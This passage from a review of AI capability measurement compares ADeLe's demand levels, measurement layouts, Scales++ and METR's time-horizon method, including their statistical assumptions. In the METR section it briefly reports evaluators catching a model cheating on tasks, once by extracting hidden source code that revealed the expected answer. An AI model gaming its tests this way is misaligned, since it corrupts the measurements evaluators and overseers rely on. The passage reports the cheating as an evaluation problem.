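Accurate prediction on similar items is weak evidence that the named abilities are the real ones. Another agent, for example, could find hidden rewards only in tasks modelled on the cup game, in which an ape has to pick the cup that covers the food. The layout did not include the type of task, and the cup tasks happened to be the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. The second group therefore wrongly concluded that the agent had low object permanence and trouble with platforms. The predictions still had an almost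 perfect Brier score of 0.012, but they would presumably be wrong for a cup task that included a platform.

The layout also predicted slightly less well than the overall success rate on an agent that never failed. Its Brier score of 0.022 corresponds to forecasts of about an 85% chance of success. The limits of the prior are a more likely cause than its flatness. The layout allowed no visual ability above 6, which was the agent's estimate, and at 6 its formula gives only an 82% chance of success with a reward of size 0.5. Burden and colleagues instead attribute the result to the flat prior, which they think needs more items to reach extreme values. That seems unlikely after some 1,750 successes in a row, which would move a flat prior on a single success rate to 99.9%.

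### Cooperation in groups of agents

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used a measurement layout to study the Melting Pot contest, in which teams submitted agents that played social games alongside pre-programmed agents. The organisers had recorded which of 16 cooperative demands were present in each of the 51 test scenarios. The researchers kept seven of these demands, including reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching and following conventions, and fitted a separate layout to each entry.

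Each demand is either present or absent, so an ability here is a number from 0 to 1 that replaces a "base chance" when its demand is present. The layout multiplies the seven numbers to get the expected score.

Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, but not consistently higher cooperative abilities. Some low-scoring entries did better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The contest's organisers had reported that the winner used a hand-written policy for particular games. Tešić and colleagues suggest that several leading teams gained their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit. If so, the average score was a poor measure of the cooperative ability the contest was meant to reward.

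Most entries had 816 scores, but these came from only 51 scenarios, each repeated 16 times. Repeats reduce the effect of luck within a scenario, but they don't show how an entry would do in other scenarios with the same demands. Some demands appeared in only a handful of scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues warn that estimates of the matching abilities may be too uncertain to tell entries apart.

### When too much is as bad as too little

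More ability never hurts in any of these models, but more caution or more sociability can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends the approach to such *propensities* by giving each item a band instead of a single level:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the system's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band. A raises the peak of the curve to 1, and the slope a is steeper for narrow bands. If u is infinite, the last factor is 1, which leaves the ordinary ability curve.

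One example offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second is the correct choice because it is worth the most on average, $15. A very reckless system would pick the third and a timid one the first. On a scale of risk aversion from −3 to 3, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the formula gives a system at −1 a 100% chance of choosing correctly, a system at 1 a 54% chance, and a system at 3 a 4% chance.

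The researchers wrote rubrics for four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 rated the bands. Twelve language models then answered about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each propensity, under seven prompts that pushed them from one extreme to the other.

This gives a partial check on the measurements, because the researchers knew which way they had pushed the models. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the strength of the prompt. Introversion was the exception, with only four of the twelve models reaching 0.9. A high correlation shows that the estimates are in the right order, but not that a system measured at 2 would behave as the rubric describes for level 2.

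The researchers also tested whether propensity ratings help predict success on six ordinary benchmarks. They trained predictors on the items' ADeLe levels, with and without the propensity ratings. On benchmarks left out of the training, predictors with the ratings ranked a solved item above a failed one about 1.9 percentage points more often. The ratings gave no clear gain on benchmarks included in the training. The predictors didn't use the estimates for the models, so the result supports the item ratings more than those estimates.

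### How many answers one system must give

A psychological test might have 50 items, which is fewer than three per ability if they are spread over ADeLe's 18 demands. With 50 items, one odd answer changes the overall success rate by two percentage points. An AI system can answer all 16,108 ADeLe items, so one odd answer changes its success rate by less than a hundredth of a point. Zhou and colleagues argue that an evaluator can then estimate many more abilities without outside help.

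The number of items needed is probably well below 16,000. ADeLe gives a level full weight in the curve once it has 100 items, so covering levels 2 to 5 of 18 demands would take 7,200 items if each counted toward only one demand. The average ADeLe item counts toward about three, so about 2,400 well-chosen items could be enough. But an item counts toward several demands only when those demands tie, and ties make abilities hard to separate. A test with fewer ties would need more items, and a test with many ties needs something like a measurement layout to work out each ability from the results.

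More answers don't improve an ability estimate when success is unrelated to the items' demands. One of the 30 invented agents passed every item with a probability of one half, regardless of its demands. After more than two thousand items, its visual ability was estimated at 2.9 with a standard deviation of 1.7, which is almost exactly the flat prior. The layout correctly attributed nearly all of the agent's results to noise.

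For ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues report the width of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate at each level, averaged over the 15 models. These widths range from 0.013, for applied sciences at level 2, to 0.174, for modelling other minds at level 5. On a curve with a steepness of 1, a width of 0.174 corresponds to about a third of a level in either direction. Zhou and colleagues add that the widths matter less than they seem to, because the curve is fitted to all the levels together.

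The reported intervals look too narrow for the number of items on the curves. The natural-science curve has only 57 items at level 2, and the reported interval there is 0.025 wide. By the usual formula, a system that solves 91% of 57 items has an interval about 0.15 wide, six times the reported width. It is therefore safer to use the published widths to see which demands are measured worst than to treat them as margins of error. The widths also leave out errors in the ratings, which don't shrink as the number of answers grows.

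Running the full set can be expensive. A reasoning model that used its whole allowance of 16,384 tokens on every item would write about 264 million tokens. ADeLe-Light, the reduced set of 6,179 items, would reduce this to about 101 million. The cut removed mainly near-duplicates, so the sparse levels lost less. Thinning every level equally would have widened the intervals by about 60%. Zhou and colleagues recommend the reduced set for costly systems and for decisions during development, and the full set for final results.

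### Choosing items by their demands

The IRT methods for shortening a benchmark choose its questions using the answers of hundreds of other models. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) chooses them by their demands instead. GPT-4o rates every question on 16 of the ADeLe rubrics, a program groups questions with similar ratings, and the evaluator tests the new model on one question from each group.

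The final estimate of the full score combines two estimates. The first is an average that weights each answer in proportion to the size of its group. The second predicts the results on untested questions by fitting a curve for each demand, assuming, as ADeLe does, that the system fails at level 20.

Bean and colleagues tested this on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks with 28,659 questions, using 95 models whose full scores they knew.

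| Share of questions used | Average error, random choice | Average error, IRT fitted on 300 models | Average error, Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (about 72) | 4.2 points | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.5% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the improvement from 4.2 to 3.2 at the smallest size is equivalent to adding about 70% more randomly chosen questions. At the larger sizes, the advantage over random choice is small or absent. The advantage over IRT is mainly that the method needs less computation, since rating a question takes 16 calls to a language model, while IRT needs answers from 300 models.

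The method is most useful for a new benchmark that few models have taken. Bean and colleagues tested six recent models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for which no public record of models' individual answers existed. With 1% of the questions, the average error was 3.5 points for Scales++ and 5.3 points when the questions were chosen at random. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2 points.

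Seventy-two questions are enough here because they are used to estimate only one number, the model's performance on a particular benchmark. Estimates of 16 abilities from the same 72 answers would be far less certain, and Bean and colleagues don't report ability profiles or check how accurate such profiles would be.

### What a prior brings in

With few answers, the prior can determine the result, but leaving it out is not always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* uses no prior and picks the propensity that makes the answers most probable. When OpenAI's o1 was pushed as far as possible towards not answering, this method gave an estimate of −13.68 with an error of ±393, on a scale from −3 to 3, because the answers set no lower limit. A flat prior between −3 and 3 would have produced a plausible number, but that number would have depended heavily on the prior. ADeLe's assumption that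 systems fail at level 20 has a similar effect when the curve is flat.

A prior can also have unintended consequences. Tešić and colleagues expected entries to do well in scenarios without cooperative demands, so they gave the base chance a prior with an average of 0.83. But their formula multiplies seven numbers that all equal the base chance when there are no demands, so the prior implies an average score of only 0.42 in those scenarios. This probably did little harm with hundreds of scores per entry, but it would matter with only ten.

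None of this makes a measurement populational unless a prior comes from other systems' results. Burden and colleagues used no such results, and took the limits of most of their priors from the tasks, such as the greatest distance to a reward. In the example with memory and navigation, suppose weak navigation was ten times as common as weak memory among models tested earlier. An evaluator who starts from those odds ends with odds of 0.87 to 1 for weak memory instead of 8.7 to 1, and concludes that the system is slightly more likely to have weak navigation, although its own answers favor weak memory. Testing more models could change the starting odds and reverse the conclusion, even with no new answers from this system.

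Borrowing a prior like this can be sensible when there are few answers, and the prior matters less as answers accumulate. If the system took two more sets of three items with the same results, the odds would be about 65 to 1 in favour of weak memory, even with the borrowed prior.

Other kinds of borrowing from other systems' results don't diminish as a system's own data grows. Tešić and colleagues fitted each entry separately, but they chose their seven demands because scores across the leading entries were lower when those demands were present. A different set of entries could have led to a different list of abilities, however many games each entry played.

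## Can human working time serve as the scale?

The time a person needs for a task has a familiar unit and can be measured without testing any AI system. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, built its best-known measure, the *time horizon*, on this idea. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time.

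The two hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard the task is, not how long the system works. AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Timing the people

The 2025 study used 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 take a person between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one task of about an hour was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. The remaining seven were research-engineering problems, each counted as eight hours.

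METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the longer tasks in the same computer environment as the AI systems, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's own staff timed the single-step tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour. For the eight-hour problems, METR fixed the time and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

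METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 of the original tasks because they had no usable times for them. The suite later grew to 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of these have lengths estimated by an expert instead of measured.

### From successes to a horizon

A system attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results:

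P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the system's time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the IRT curve with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. Since t comes from human times, one system's answers are enough to estimate h and β.

The formula is easier to use with odds, because the odds of success equal (h/t)^β. Suppose a system solves 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The odds are then 4, 1 and ¼. Each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by four, so β is 1. The odds equal 1 at one hour, so h is one hour. Real results don't fit the formula this exactly, so METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most probable.

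The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (¼)^(1/β), or 15 minutes in the example. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be one hour, but the 80% horizon would be less than four minutes. In the 2025 study, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long.

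METR estimates confidence intervals by drawing random samples of task families (groups of similar tasks), then of tasks, then of attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction.

### Does one model's horizon depend on another's?

Kwa and colleagues contrast their method with IRT on this point, because they compute each system's horizon individually. METR (2026) likewise describes the fit as "fully separable by LLM" in a March note on its modelling assumptions. Each model has its own h and β, so adding a model leaves the others' horizons unchanged.

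The fits do share some inputs, including task weights. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. The weights depend on the task suite, not on any model's results.

Until 3 March 2026, the fit also included a penalty on steep curves, which METR now calls a mistake. The penalty pulled each model's slope towards zero, not towards the average of other models, so each horizon was still independent of the others. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an unofficial summary, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12.0 hours, down from the 14.5 hours first reported. A non-populational score can therefore change when the method is corrected, even if the model gives no new answers and no other models are added.

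Other systems influence which tasks METR needs, because a suite becomes uninformative once models solve most of it. This affects the single-step tasks less than most, since their writers hadn't seen any AI attempts. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger suite in January, most of the new horizons fell within the old confidence intervals.

Fitting each model's curve to its own results alone makes predictions less accurate. METR's March note compared several ways of fitting the curve by predicting each model's results on task families left out of the fit, and the best method gave all models the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 26 systems, where a shared slope beat METR's standard fit on all but one of 12 measures of prediction. Their own methods predicted better still, but those methods also pool all the systems. With a shared slope, adding a model changes the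 slope and therefore every model's horizon. An evaluator could fix the slope at its current value, as IRT users can fix item difficulties, but that value would still come from a group of systems.

### Near the end of the task suite

The choice of slope matters most for the strongest models. They solve most of the suite, so METR has few tasks near the length where they fail half the time, and none longer than 30 hours. The March note shows how much the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, depended on choices that METR considers reasonable or used as checks.

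| How METR calculated it | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Rough correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |

In the second row, strangely, better results produced a lower horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks, so removing those failures lowers the horizon. As with the flatter curves in ADeLe, part of the measured ability comes from extrapolation.

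The drop in the last row comes almost entirely from a few public research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

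Later that month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored such attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
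| Failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. All three come from this model's results alone, so an estimate that doesn't depend on other systems can still be imprecise.

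The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week exceeds the old suite's 16-hour limit, so the one-week figure depends on the new tasks and the times assigned to them.

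In the 2025 figures, which are now out of date, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (interval 166 to 240 days). On the 228-task suite, Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days for models since 2023 (interval 104 to 158 days).

### A stopwatch and a rubric

ADeLe's volume scale also measures human time logarithmically, but a language model estimates the time from a written description. One volume level is a tenfold increase in time, which adds 2.3 to ln t, so a METR slope of 0.6 equals a steepness of about 1.4 per volume level.

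The volume scale is coarser than METR's horizon. Level 4 covers tasks of 100 to 1,000 minutes, so a two-hour task and a 16-hour task get the same level, while METR's horizon for a model could rise eightfold between them. All longer tasks fall in the top level, which has no upper limit, so a task of one working week gets the same level as a two-month one.

Timing one person on a task is only slightly more accurate than an informed estimate of how long the task takes. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error. A factor of four is about 0.6 of a volume level, so a rater as good as METR's researchers would usually pick the right level or an adjacent one. These figures don't show whether GPT-4o is that good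 at judging working times.

Errors in time estimates do more harm when they lean in one direction. For the software test SWE-bench Verified, people read the problems and estimated how long each would take. Kwa and colleagues had professionals do four of the tasks labelled as taking less than 15 minutes, a label the study had converted to 3.9 minutes. The tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. On two tasks labelled as taking one to four hours, the estimates were about right.

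When the human times for easy tasks are underestimated, weak models get horizons that are too low, and progress looks too fast. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds and OpenAI's o1 had one of 51 minutes, a 62-fold difference. On METR's own tasks, their horizons were 6.4 and 39 minutes, a sixfold difference. Poor time estimates explain only part of this discrepancy, because the tasks also differed and the SWE-bench estimates assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code.

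The two scales also treat repetition differently. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. ADeLe's volume scale is meant to capture this kind of added length, and its other scales capture what makes each problem hard, whereas METR has a single scale for both.

### Whose working time?

METR used five issues from one of its own software projects to test how familiarity with the code affects working time. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on the issues that both groups attempted. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

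The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. AI systems failed all 30 attempts at one issue that took a maintainer five minutes. METR therefore advises reading "a two-hour task" as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

If maintainers were ten times faster on every task, using their times instead would divide every horizon by ten and leave the doubling time unchanged. If their speed advantage varied with task length, the trend would change too, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

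Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's staff supplied the times for the single-step tasks, but contractors did the longer tasks, which matter for today's models. The sample is small, however, with 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 study, of which only 286 succeeded.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If one person finishes in an hour and three give up, the task counts as one hour. Kwa and colleagues say they may have underestimated the longest tasks for this reason. However, errors in the recorded times probably have the opposite effect, because the longest recorded times are often overestimates.

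ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong too.

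METR also calculated the horizon of the people it had timed, using the same method as for AI systems. They were paid for up to eight hours per task, but their horizon was only about 1.5 hours. METR considers this artificially low, since the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Still, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that took eight hours for the people who completed them, which is not the same as matching a professional who has eight hours.

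### Equal times, unequal difficulty

Some tasks, such as simple spatial reasoning, are quick for people but hard for AI systems, while others take people a very long time and AI systems very little. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) concludes that human time alone cannot explain all improvements in AI capability.

METR's own results for GPT-5 are evidence that working time alone doesn't determine how difficult a task is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so if working time determined difficulty, it should succeed about half the time on each task of roughly that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length decided most of these outcomes, and a single number can't show what it was, though an ability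 profile could record it.

METR replies that it doesn't claim to measure all intellectual work. In a follow-up study, it found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A horizon is therefore specific to a kind of work, so a figure such as "two hours" is incomplete without "on software tasks".

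Even within software, equal proportional increases in human time do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI systems and compared this with its human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

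If a model solves 50% of 4-minute tasks and 46% of 15-minute tasks, raising its success rate by four percentage points moves its horizon from 4 to 15 minutes. If its success rate fell more steeply with task length, the same gain would barely change the horizon.

The flat stretch may exist because people spend much of a short task on things that aren't difficult. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

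Nguyen and Fithian's correction uses the results of all 26 systems, so a horizon adjusted with it would be populational. Their finding is more useful as a warning about how to read the scale, and it matters less for current models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes.

### Messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program can score them, whereas real projects often have vague goals, changing circumstances and mistakes that nobody can undo. To see how much this difference matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as having limited resources or involving a novel situation. The average task had 3.2 and none had more than 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

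Each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate to about 8 percentage points below the rate predicted from the task's length. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 points in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. METR's main reply to the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic is therefore that messiness lowers success rates but doesn't seem to slow their improvement. The range of the tasks limits this evidence, since even the messier half was much tidier than a research project.

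METR has since found that AI systems perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The horizon of about a working week is therefore weak evidence about how models would handle a week of work that depends on judgment.

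## What is one level worth, and does a human reference bring a population back?

A system with an ability of 4 is more able than one with an ability of 2, but the order alone doesn't show that it is twice as able. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types by how freely someone can renumber them without losing information. Perrier gives an AI example of each type.

| Type of scale | Renumbering that loses nothing | Example | What the numbers support |
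|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any new set of distinct labels | A model's architecture | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Rank on a leaderboard | Higher or lower |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | A capability score from IRT | Comparing gaps |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Training time or energy use | "Twice as much" |

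Claims about the speed of progress need at least an interval scale. If the best model scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, and progress seems to speed up. Taking square roots gives 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, and progress seems to slow down. All three versions rank the models identically, so someone who knows only the ranking can't choose between them.

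Saying that one model is "twice as able" as another also requires a scale with a true zero. Adding 100 to each of the original scores leaves the yearly gains at 10, but the second model's score is then only about 9% higher than the first's, instead of double.

Zhou and colleagues aimed for ratio scales, on which an item at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. They argue that psychologists can manage without a zero because no person has zero ability, but a machine can have none. They also point out that researchers often treat rating scales with five or more steps as interval scales. However, that convention is for choosing statistical methods and can't make the steps equal.

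### Does capability have a good y-axis?

A more general objection is that no chart of AI capability has a vertical axis whose units mean the same thing all the way up. For a test score to measure capability, it has to reflect a skill, such as answering maths questions, and that skill has to reflect what people care about, such as being good at maths.

Both steps preserve order even if the links are loose. If one system beats another on a good maths test, it is probably better at maths. But the steps preserve the size of the lead only if both links are nearly exact. For instance, typing speed is a ratio scale, and fast typists may tend to make better secretaries, but doubling someone's speed doesn't make them twice as good a secretary.

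A familiar unit isn't enough to establish how much one level is worth. METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, Opus 4.6 would have added more than all earlier progress in AI, but measured in doublings, the gain is 1.3.

Defenders of each method can answer this objection by claiming less. They can treat a percentage as the share of questions answered correctly on one test, and an Elo rating as an estimate of how likely a system is to win. METR can say that it measures how long tasks take people, and leave open whether ability grows with that time or with its logarithm.

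The gaps between ECI scores are harder to justify because they depend on the assumed S-curve. Epoch can argue that a particular finding holds under several plausible curves, but it has to check this for each finding.

A more hopeful reply comes from the history of temperature measurement. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so early thermometers that agreed at two fixed points could disagree at temperatures in between. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that singled out one scale, but AI evaluation has no such theory.

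ADeLe instead defines the size of a level by how rare success is among people. This gives the steps between levels a meaning that doesn't depend on an assumed curve. The definition implies a claim that human test results could contradict, but it doesn't prove that the steps are equal amounts of capability.

### Three people in 10^l

Zhou and colleagues place an item at level l if a random sample of 10^l people has at least a 95% chance of containing someone who answers it correctly. The sample has 100 people at level 2 and 100,000 at level 5.

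The definition makes sense only with the *lowest* l that meets this condition, although the preprint uses the *highest*. A larger sample is always more likely to contain a success, so any item that somebody can solve would meet the condition at every level above some point.

The share of people who succeed follows from the rule. If that share is p, one person fails with probability 1 − p, and all 10^l people fail with probability (1 − p)^(10^l). The rule requires this to be at most 0.05. At the limit,

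(1 − p)^(10^l) = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 10^l × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / 10^l

About three people in 10^l can therefore solve the hardest items at level l. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, by Peter Romero and colleagues, gives this proportion as p = √10 × 10^(−L). Since √10 is 3.16, the two agree within about 5% from level 2 up. Zhou and colleagues also give a looser rule of thumb, that one person in 10^(l−1) succeeds.

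| Level | Lowest share under the 95% rule | √10 × 10^(−L) | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 32% | 100% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 0.32% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.030% | 0.032% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.0030% | 0.0032% | 0.01% |

The rule of thumb looks about three times too generous, but it describes a typical item, while the 95% rule marks the hard end of a level. Level 2 runs from 26% of people down to 3%, and the rule of thumb's 10% is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

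The rule of thumb came from the knowledge scales, whose levels roughly follow the stages of schooling. Zhou and colleagues looked at OECD figures on how many people reach each stage and allowed for specialisation, because far more than one person in 10,000 has a graduate degree but few have one in the field a given question comes from. The team then extended the tenfold step to the other scales.

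### What "twice the demand" could mean

Zhou and colleagues also explain doubling in a way that doesn't fit this unit. Because they fit logistic curves, they suggest that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success. Romero and colleagues repeat this as a design goal of the rubrics. Log-odds are positive when success is more likely than failure, zero when they are equally likely, and negative when success is less likely.

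If log-odds halved each time the level doubled, they would never reach zero. A system with log-odds of 4 at level 1 (98% success) would have 2 at level 2 (88%), 1 at level 4 (73%) and 0.5 at level 8 (62%). Its success would never fall to 50%, so it would have no midpoint and no ability in the usual sense. On the curves ADeLe fits, log-odds fall by a constant amount per level, so they do reach zero.

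The human unit gives levels a better meaning. If the share of people who succeed at level L is 10^(−L), doubling the level squares the share. For example, one person in a hundred succeeds at level 2, and one in ten thousand at level 4.

But this works only if level 0 is the point at which everyone succeeds, and Romero and colleagues are inconsistent about that. They sometimes use L = −log₁₀(p), which puts universal success at 0, and sometimes the formula with √10, which puts it at 0.5. The half-level shift doesn't affect the gaps between levels, but it changes their ratios. For example, items that 10% and 1% of people solve are at levels 1 and 2 on the first formula, which makes the harder item twice as demanding. On the second formula they are at 1.5 and 2.5, which makes it 1.67 times as demanding.

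An ability level isn't a percentile either. Imagine 100 questions from 100 trades, each of which only 1% of the people in that trade can answer. By the rule of thumb, all the questions are at level 3. If nobody can answer more than one, a system that answers 50 has an ability of about 3 and outperforms everyone. If the same 1% of people could answer all 100, a system with the same results would be behind one person in every hundred. The share of people who solve each question can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show whether the same people solve them all.

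### Checking the levels against people

Zhou and colleagues set the levels by judgment when they wrote the rubrics. Romero and colleagues tried to check the spacing between levels with results from five collections of text-only questions that people had already answered.

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR, an open test of reasoning | About 97,000 people in the original sample, mostly students and three-quarters of them in the United States | 25 |
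| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, recruited at ages 40 to 69 | 13 |
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14 | 300 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and Britain | 401 |

None of these groups resembles the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to adjust the success rates. Each prompt described the test-takers, gave the question and its success rate, and asked what percentage of people worldwide would answer correctly under similar conditions. The model had to allow for age, access to schooling, forgetting, health and language.

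In one PISA question, a man's steps per minute divided by the length of his pace in metres equals 140. Pupils have to find the walking speed of Bernard, whose pace is 0.80 metres. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he covers 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. In the PISA sample, 19% got it right. A language model then has to estimate how a random person would do, in a population that includes many adults who have not used a formula for decades.

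Nobody has given these questions to a sample of the whole world, so we can't check that guess against a correct answer. Romero and colleagues tested a smaller step. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the men or one country's pupils, and asked them for the rate among everyone who took the test, which the researchers already knew.

The average error on ICAR was 3 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. It was 9 to 11 points on PISA and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

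A baseline for these errors is to use the subgroup's own rate, unadjusted, as the estimate. On ICAR, this gives an average error of about 7 points, which the language models roughly halved. On TIMSS, the models added little or nothing. The baseline error there is about 13 points, and only two of the five models beat it, by a point or less. The unadjusted rates also had a higher correlation with the true rates, 0.83 against 0.53 to 0.71 for the models. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of figures average over different samples of questions and countries.

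Romero and colleagues also grouped the TIMSS countries by how well the estimates worked. In one group, mostly Western and English-speaking countries such as the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In the other, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02. The average errors were similar, at 14 and 15 points, but in the second group the models' estimates showed almost no relation to which questions were harder. The researchers interpret this as sensitivity to cultural distance. This is a serious weakness in a scale meant to represent the world, because most people live outside the countries where the method works best.

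The models' estimates also differ from one another. In another comparison of 57 TIMSS estimates, DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were on average 9 percentage points from the reference rates, while the other four models' were 43 to 45 points away. If all five were estimating the same items, DeepSeek's answers must have differed from each of the others' by at least 34 points on average. For example, an item that 50% of people can solve and one that 16% can solve are 34 points, or half a level, apart, so the choice of language model affects the scale.

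### When a level is worth 32 and when it is worth 1.6

To find out how much each level is worth, Romero and colleagues chose the items for each dimension by the rule used for ADeLe's curves. They averaged the estimated human difficulty of the items at each level and fitted a straight line to the averages. If the line rises by m per level, each additional level divides the share of people who succeed by B = 10^m. The rubrics are built on the assumption that m = 1, so B = 10.

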